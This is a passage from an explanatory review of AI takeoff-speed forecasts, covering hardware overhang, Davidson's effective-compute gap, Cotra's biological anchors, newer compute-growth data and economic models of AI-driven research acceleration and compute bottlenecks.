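Kokotajlo worries about a hardware overhang, a stock of computing hardware far larger than the first transformative system needs. A developer with one could copy the system, run it faster or scale it up at once. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* extends the example of a late transformer. In this scenario, the paper introducing the transformer comes out in 2032, when far more hardware exists, and a "GPT-8" follows by 2035. In reality, GPT-4 came six years after that paper.

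Whether a later arrival of AGI means a larger hardware overhang depends on the reason for the delay. If AGI is late because a necessary idea is missing, chip factories keep running and the stock of hardware grows. If it is late because it needs more computation than anyone can yet afford, developers will use new hardware as fast as they can get it, and the first AGI will need nearly all of it.

Spare hardware would also make the predecessors more useful. Davidson expects that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models. Developers could use this hardware to let a model reason for longer or to pick the best of many attempts. He thinks this alone could easily bring AGI forward by about five years. Using the spare chips this way would then narrow the capability gap before AGI arrived, although a design quite different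 from its predecessors could still be run on all that hardware at once.

If transformative AI arrives early, there is also an overhang, because companies could still move a much larger share of the world's chips into training. Davidson gives this rapid scaling a central role in takeoffs that last less than a year. On a long timeline, companies may already have moved most of the chips they can, and chips may be approaching physical limits. Similarly, *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that more investment before takeoff makes takeoff significantly faster if investment has not yet reached its maximum, but that raising investment earlier doesn't change the top speed if it will reach the maximum anyway.

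Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, also predicts slower takeoffs on longer timelines. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, improving chip designs or building more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early intelligence explosion would run mainly on software. A late one would be more likely to depend on chip production, which takes longer to expand. The note's other reason, covered in the previous section, is that if improvements are hard to achieve, AGI will arrive both late and gradually.

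A long timeline by itself is weak evidence about takeoff speed. It suggests a sudden takeoff if the missing piece is an efficient new design, and a gradual one if all the remaining work is difficult.

### What a short timeline implies about breakthroughs

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also infers that if high-level machine intelligence is close, very few breakthroughs can remain, so a jump from the last one is more likely. The date is evidence of how much work is left, not a cause of the jump, so someone who changes their mind about the date should also change their mind about the size of the last step.

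However, "few" in that model can mean none. Deep learning might need only minor improvements and somewhat more computation. In that case there is no last breakthrough to cause a jump, and only the question about hardware remains. A short timeline is therefore compatible with both the smoothest path and one very large step. Telling these apart requires knowing why the forecaster expects AGI soon. Someone extrapolating steady improvement in language models has little reason to expect a final leap, while someone who thinks a single missing idea will be found within five years has good reason to expect one.

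The inference from an early AGI date to a large last step also assumes that breakthroughs keep arriving at roughly their past rate. If AI already does much of the research, many breakthroughs could fit into a few years. The acceleration that makes AGI come early on a gradual path therefore also weakens the inference.

### Whether early and gradual is safest

These links matter for policy because some people have used them to argue for going faster. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. He argued that coordination would be easier, the compute overhang would be smaller, and a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt.

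*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument for that path in detail, although neither author fully accepts it or speaks for OpenAI. The argument has three parts. First, a gradual takeoff is safer because safety research and regulation can keep up, and because people can use each generation of AI to help align the next. Second, takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it starts soon. Third, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they can see. The authors concede that a long timeline with an equally gradual takeoff would be better still, so the argument depends on the claim that waiting makes takeoff more sudden.

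Their first reason for that claim is the growing overhang, which is likely only under the conditions already described. Their second is that coordination was unusually easy at the time, because there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western and mostly concerned about AI risk. Forethought agrees that China would have more influence on a longer timeline, but also expects governments to be better prepared and safety research to be further along. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that the risk can become very small only with many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so coordination among Western companies probably wouldn't be enough even now.

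Companies also can't simply choose a slow takeoff. A commenter on the reconstruction pointed out that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can only accelerate. The commenter compared two possible worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. With these numbers, acceleration raises the overall chance of survival if the second world is even 3% likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration adds 45 percentage points in the second world, for which the commenter gives no evidence.

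An overhang is also harmful only if developers use it up quickly. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that if using it up takes as long as the gradual takeoff would have, people have just as much time to work with increasingly powerful systems. So anyone who thinks an overhang is harmful, and expects even a slow takeoff to last only a couple of years, must think that developers could absorb the extra hardware within months.

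The most direct reply, which follows from the fixed-difficulty claim, is that releasing useful AI early also brings transformative AI closer, because useful AI speeds up AI research. Another commenter objected that the reconstruction's graph shows the early and late paths taking equally long to climb through the same capabilities, and estimated that a six-month pause now would remove about three months later on. By that estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable. Davidson's trade-off implies a similar exchange rate. Takeoff lasts two years longer but AGI arrives three years sooner, so takeoff starts five years earlier, and each added year of takeoff has to be worth two and a half of the years lost before it. One participant in the discussion estimated that takeoff time is ten times as valuable for alignment research as earlier time, which would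 justify the exchange. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it would probably be lower for anything that takes many years to build, such as an international agreement.

By late 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was arguing for the opposite policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He later proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such a wait in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

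A longer pause would gain more time, but a ban on large training runs alone would let chips accumulate and create the overhang that Altman warns about. Restricting chip production as well would avoid much of that overhang. One commenter thought restricting chips might even be easier than coordinating software developers, since chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries and a few firms in it could slow everyone down.

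## Estimating the gap in training compute

How long takeoff lasts depends on the size of the gap and on how fast developers cross it. In 2023 Davidson estimated both, measuring the gap in training compute. His model builds on a 2020 forecast, and newer data have since made some of its inputs outdated.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Cotra used the human brain as a guide and guessed that the model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed, ten times the central estimate for the brain. It would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training cost is then a product:

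training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds of thinking per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows with the number of parameters. The biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon length, Cotra's term for how many seconds the model must run per data point. A model learning to write grammatical English gets feedback on every word, while one learning from the results of long projects might run for months or years before getting any. The median estimate of training compute ranges from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon length. Cotra combined these figures with estimates based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime of learning, then projected when developers could afford that much computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

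Cotra thought that predecessors trained on short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. In customer service, for example, a company could train a language model on transcripts of calls and then improve it with customers' ratings. But the usefulness of these predecessors did not make the forecast date for transformative AI any earlier.

### The effective FLOP gap

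Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy added that effect. Its central quantity is the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value in 2020. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts as doubling the computation. Davidson's best guess was that 20% of tasks would take 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms and 100% would take 10³⁶, a gap of four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

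The time to cross the gap is the distance divided by the speed. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases:

| Case | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | half a year |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The speed has three components, which add because orders of magnitude are logarithms. In the decade before the slides, higher spending raised the effective compute of the largest training runs by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper computation by 0.1 and better algorithms by 0.4, for a total of about 1. Davidson expected spending's contribution to fall to 0.3 during takeoff as companies ran into limits on budgets and chips. He expected AI's help with research to raise the other two to 0.2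 and 0.8, bringing the total to 1.3.

The median gap of 3.5 in the slides is close to the report's best guess of 4, and the difference comes mostly from how Davidson handled uncertainty. He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Some draws combined an AGI that took fairly little compute to train with a very wide gap, which made no sense because it implied that AI could already do much of the world's work. Davidson therefore redrew any sample that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median from 4 to 3.3.

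Simple division is also misleading because the first part of the gap is the quickest to cross. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and no help from AI, Davidson calculated a takeoff of about eight years. Companies could cover roughly one order of magnitude quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training run, and the other three would take about eight years at 0.4 a year. A gap of two would take only two or three years, much less than half as long.

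In the full model, extra bottlenecks lengthen takeoff from eight years to twelve, and AI's contribution to research and the economy then shortens it to about five. The simulations use a smaller gap, which lowers the median to four years. The median falls to about three when Davidson allows that AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

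Davidson's personal estimates have the same median of three years but a wider range on both sides, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He includes the shorter times because capability could jump suddenly, which the model leaves out. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. The longer times allow for slow deployment and tedious work such as gathering data.

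### Where the four orders of magnitude came from

Davidson had to estimate the gap indirectly because no one had built the system at either end of it. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the largest training run so far used 3 × 10²⁴, the whole distance to AGI is about 11.5 orders of magnitude, and the gap must be smaller than that. Davidson's report gives this distance as 7.5, which Astral Codex Ten takes to be an error. This doesn't affect the result, because Davidson then assumes that a model 300 times larger than those of early 2023 still couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks, and this leaves nine orders of magnitude, which is the correct figure if the distance is 11.5. The upper limit is only as reliable as the estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP, which came from Cotra's reasoning about brains.

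Comparing generations of language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them might take two more improvements of that size (300 × 300 is 90,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude). The factor of 300 comes from actual training runs, but the number of improvements is only an impression from using the two models. Trends in language benchmarks look like slightly firmer evidence. They suggest that models will solve some tests with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others, and Davidson expected the tasks in a whole economy to vary more than that.

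Brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. People whose brains are 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Extrapolating to a brain ten times the size gives about 120 points, since a tenfold increase is roughly 24 successive increases of 10%. Davidson thought 120 points would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. If one goes by how much a person learns in a lifetime, it might need only ten times as much, which would make the gap one order of magnitude. He calls the extrapolation heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single quantity, when a machine might do a fifth of people's tasks very cheaply because it never forgets or gets tired, and be hopeless at the rest. Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees have the same weakness.

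Of the remaining two considerations, one suggests a small gap and the other a large one. Most jobs are bundles of connected tasks, so an AI that can do only a few of them is hard to use without redesigning the job. Davidson's definition allows a year for such changes. If a year is too short, AI may have to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before it can usefully do part of it, which would make the gap small. But if short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks and the rest need long horizons, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. A month-long horizon is about 260,000 times as long as a ten-second one, and in Cotra's formula training compute rises in proportion to horizon length.

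Later experience has weakened this last argument somewhat. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that AI can now do tasks that take people hours, and that most human work doesn't require planning years ahead. Evidently, a model can do tasks lasting hours without needing thousands of times as much training compute as it would for tasks lasting seconds. Cotra had suspected something similar about customer service, where a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said and hardly at all on how the call will end.

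The estimate of four orders of magnitude is therefore a compromise between an argument for two and an argument for five. On investment alone, a gap of two orders of magnitude would give a takeoff of two or three years, while a gap of five would give one of about ten.

### What changes with the difficulty of AGI

The cost of training AGI affects Davidson's results more than any other input, including the gap. He ran the simulations again with a distribution centred on 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶:

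| | AGI takes about 10³⁶ FLOP | AGI takes about 10³¹ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2033 |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Longest tenth of takeoffs | over 12.5 years | over 6.1 years |

When AGI is easier to develop, it arrives a decade sooner and after a shorter takeoff, because the gap is smaller and companies can still shift more of the world's chips into training.

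In another comparison, Davidson widened the gap as he raised the training requirement, reasoning that a very hard AGI probably leaves more room for useful predecessors. If AGI takes 10³³ FLOP and the gap is three orders of magnitude, full automation comes in 2038. It comes in 2044 with 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six. Cotra's method puts transformative AI in 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same three training requirements. A million-fold increase in the requirement delays the forecast date by 19 years under Cotra's method but by only 12 under Davidson's, where earlier systems do part of the work and investment grows faster.

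### Why start at 20%?

Davidson admits that 20% of tasks is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5% of tasks, and by 50% the world might already be unrecognisable. World output is about $100 trillion a year and labour earns about half of it, so at 20% AI could add about $10 trillion a year.

The length of takeoff depends on which tasks are counted as well as on the percentage chosen. The median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research, compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the economy as a whole. The research period starts earlier because AI can do a fifth of research tasks before it can do a fifth of other work.

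Counting back from full automation avoids the need to choose a starting point. In the median simulation results, ten years before full automation, world output has a doubling time of 21 years, which is ordinary growth. Five years before, the doubling time is 8.4 years; two years before, it is 2.4 years; and one year before, it is 0.7 years. Someone living through this would see growth of 8% or 9% a year for a while before it went above 30%, and most people would call that gradual. But the model assumes that businesses use AI as soon as it is good enough, and Davidson says this probably makes the growth rates too high.

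### GATE

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a related economic model, *GATE* (2025). According to the AI Futures Project, both models use Cotra's method for the cost of training AGI and then let AI take over research tasks between the 20% and 100% levels. *GATE* expresses the gap as a share of the whole distance to AGI:

gap fraction = [C(100%) − C(20%)] / [C(100%) − C(start)]

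Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute needed for each level of automation, and C(start) is the model's starting point. A fraction of 0 means AI automates nothing until AGI arrives, and a fraction of 1 means automation begins immediately and proceeds steadily. Epoch AI uses 0.52. In the paper's example, the whole distance is 11 orders of magnitude, so the gap is about 5.7 orders of magnitude, noticeably wider than Davidson's.

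A gap defined as a fraction can never exceed the distance to AGI, so the modellers don't have to throw out impossible combinations as Davidson did. But their estimate of the fraction is no better founded than Davidson's. It assumes that AI will be able to automate a substantial share of work after another decade of growth in training compute, or five orders of magnitude, and one source for that assumption is Davidson. For the lower end, Epoch AI supposes that two orders of magnitude more training compute might take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy, which gives a fraction of about 0.4. *GATE* shows that another group found the concept useful, but it isn't independent evidence that the gap is wide.

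### Is capability a smooth function of compute?

Both models assume that more effective compute brings steadily more automation. Astral Codex Ten describes this assumption as the main difference between Davidson and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's researchers think someone might invent a kind of AI that works far better than deep learning. Davidson treats this possibility partly as evidence for a very narrow gap. Astral Codex Ten objects that a new design needn't lie on the same curve relating compute to automation, since it could give better results with less computation, and a sufficiently clever person might think of it tomorrow. This objection seems right, and no choice of gap size can represent such a design. Davidson's model describes how the current approach might lead to AGI, so it doesn't help someone who expects a different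 approach to get there.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so capability may rise smoothly with compute on one test and jump suddenly on another. Davidson's measure has less of this problem than a test score because a percentage of 2020 wages has a fixed meaning. But no one has measured how that percentage rises with compute, so a smooth rise is an assumption.

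A system's capability also depends on more than its training compute. OpenAI found that having a model write 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved its results as much as making it 30 times larger. Davidson thought that techniques like this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, a large part of the gap.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. It doesn't measure what the model gains later from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to a Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability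 index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

Davidson's framework can account for reinforcement learning by counting it as an algorithmic improvement. But researchers must then infer effective compute from a model's capabilities, which it was meant to predict.

### Newer data on the speed

The growth rate of effective compute has been easier to check than the size of the gap. In 2025, John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data, and Astral Codex Ten reports the results. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Their forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which they had assumed would be 1.3-fold a year but was about threefold.

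Cotra warned that the estimate of algorithmic progress had the least research behind it of any part of the forecast. It relied mainly on a paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that narrow tests are easier to optimise for. Later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones. Davidson knowingly kept Cotra's cautious assumption in the model, even though recent growth was about one order of magnitude a year according to the slides.

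When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the predicted arrival of AGI moved to about 2030. Takeoff also shortens, because at the measured rate developers would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in just under four years without extra help from AI, half the time Davidson had calculated for human investment alone. The conservative case looks especially dated because it assumes 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, about half the rate developers were already achieving. At the measured rate, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would take less than eight years instead of sixteen.

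Algorithms may be improving even faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Multiplied by the 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation that Crox took from Epoch AI, this gives 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, a rate Davidson had expected only once AI was doing a good deal of the research. Estimates of this kind are indirect. Epoch AI puts many benchmarks on a single scale, combines the trend with data on the computation used for each model, and infers statistically how much of the improvement came from software.

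The result therefore depends on knowing the training compute, which companies usually keep secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models used. GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the estimate Crox used. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year, it would have increased almost fifty times in three years, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most about three times as much as GPT-4. If outsiders also overestimated how fast Anthropic's training compute was growing, they attributed to compute some gains that came from algorithms.

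A shortage of computation slows AI progress less when that progress comes mostly from better algorithms. The world's supply of chips eventually limits the size of a single training run. No similar limit applies to the discovery of better algorithms, although researchers do need computation for experiments. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that computation can probably keep growing on trend until 2030, and lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of a slowdown. Anthropic's figures suggest that such a slowdown would delay AI progress less than Davidson's model implies.

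Algorithmic progress may depend partly on growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods that, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs. In a made-up example, a design that uses only part of the network for each word makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. With such methods, some apparent algorithmic progress comes from having more compute, so the contributions of compute and algorithms to takeoff speed can't simply be added. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, when the scale has barely changed.

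Nobody has checked the size of the gap in the same way, but the new growth rates allow an indirect test of the 2023 estimates. Starting from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in early 2023 and adding 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, the best systems of late 2026 would be at roughly 10²⁸·⁵ to 10³⁰ in effective compute. Davidson's best guess for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks was 10³², at least a hundred times more. Someone who thinks today's systems can do close to 20% of those tasks has to change one of the other numbers. If AGI takes less compute than Davidson assumed and the gap is still four orders of magnitude, full automation is about three years away at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. If AGI still takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap is six or more orders of magnitude, and crossing it at the same rate takes about five years.

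## Models of AI speeding up AI research

These estimates of three and five years assume that effective compute keeps growing by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. If AI takes over AI research, that rate could rise, and each gain could bring the next one sooner. Developers might then cross the rest of the gap in months, even if no single advance is unusually large. Whether they would depends mainly on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research labour, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work.

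### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI does with a fixed stock of chips, and let L be research labour. Most models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

growth rate of A = c L^λ A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. λ measures the gain from more labour, so doubling L multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

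With only human researchers, L doesn't depend on A, and progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and therefore multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λ). If we define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, this last factor is 2^(β(1−r)). Progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and keeps the same pace if r is exactly 1.

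Suppose β = 1. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 35 months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit. A smaller β makes progress accelerate less sharply. If r is still 1.2 but β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling.

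Progress could also jump to a higher speed before any of this acceleration begins, because a company could run so many copies of its AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips could run enough AIs to do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models. This is close to Davidson's figure.

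Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore separates two questions: how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over the research, and whether it then keeps accelerating. The value of r answers only the second. The equation gives these times for a hundredfold gain in software efficiency, with β = 1 and a doubling time of 4.5 months today:

| r | Starting at today's pace | Starting ten times faster |
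| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 46 months | 4.6 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 21 months | 2.1 months |

A hundredfold gain covers two of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson's gap. If the initial jump is tenfold, developers make that gain within five months even when r is below 1 and progress is slowing. So a takeoff can be very fast without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

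### Why the series ends

Nobody expects A to become infinite, because physics and the theory of computation limit how efficient software can be. These limits mean that r must eventually fall below 1, though Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far away they are. Some problems also have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on what he calls the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation may be a bigger improvement than the last. Ord gives the example of a system whose capability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A log A. Its capability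 grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date.

In the example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to one month after 11 doublings. Training runs can currently take three months or more, so developers could keep up that pace only if each new model brought several doublings or they found a quicker way to improve models. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use better algorithms to shorten training. But after 11 doublings, software would already be about 2,000 times as efficient, so training time might become a limit too late to stop developers from crossing most of the gap.

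### Estimating r from past research

If A and L both grow at steady rates, the two effects in the equation must cancel, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Dividing one by the other gives

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of L

Researchers can therefore estimate r from history. Forethought compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a separate estimate for Forethought in 2025, using computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied chess programs in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for several areas of AI in 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds an estimate based mainly on the cost of running language models and compares it with the others:

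| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought, first paper | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

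Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below 1. The size of r matters, as well as whether it is above 1. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Progress is then ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. At that rate, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes five weeks. However, the usual maximum for λ is 1, and if λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

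If r is 1.07, as Tadepalli estimates, and β = 1, the same speed-up takes about 47 doublings, which would make software more than 100 trillion times as efficient. Software would probably reach physical limits long before that. An r slightly above 1 therefore meets the definition of an intelligence explosion, but in practice progress would hardly accelerate.

These estimates of r could be too high, because some of the apparent software progress may have come from adding chips. They could also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting people who had published papers in the field, so their figure depends on where one draws the field's boundaries. Economists have tested equations like this one mainly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, and progress in an intelligence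 explosion would be far faster.

### Whether chips would hold research back

The only input in the basic equation is labour. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't double its chips as easily as it can make its software more efficient. If experiments are essential, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort F:

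F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. F then replaces L in the growth equation. For example, suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and labour increases a thousandfold while compute stays the same.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | β below 0 |
| 1 | 32-fold | r above 2 |
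| 2 | 266-fold | r above 1 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, which is 2 in this example however much labour is available. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find, meaning β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing got much cheaper between 2014 and 2024, while researchers' wages did not fall. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. Using 27 observations, each for one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

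Another estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Those experiments need more compute as the largest models grow. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

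Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, the results wouldn't be affected, but they would be if the true ratio changed over time. This problem is worst for the second estimate, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the data can't show the effect of a change.

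The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. AI might do this better, and could also choose experiments more carefully. But if some important methods work only at full size, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there were.

### More copies or better researchers

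Counting AI researchers as a single quantity implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

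AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both have to improve fast enough. If AI gets more efficient but can't take over new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit total research. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well research tasks substitute for one another, AI that can do half of them can raise total research by at most a factor of six, however cheap it is to run. If it can do 90% of them, the maximum is a factor of about 370. If AI takes over more tasks but doesn't get more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread across them, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

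To estimate how fast capability improves, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Based on how long people took on METR's 96 tasks, each doubling then automates about 60% of the remaining research. Tadepalli counts only the growth in time horizons that came from better software, which is less than half of the total.

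The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. In simulations that drew all the inputs from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

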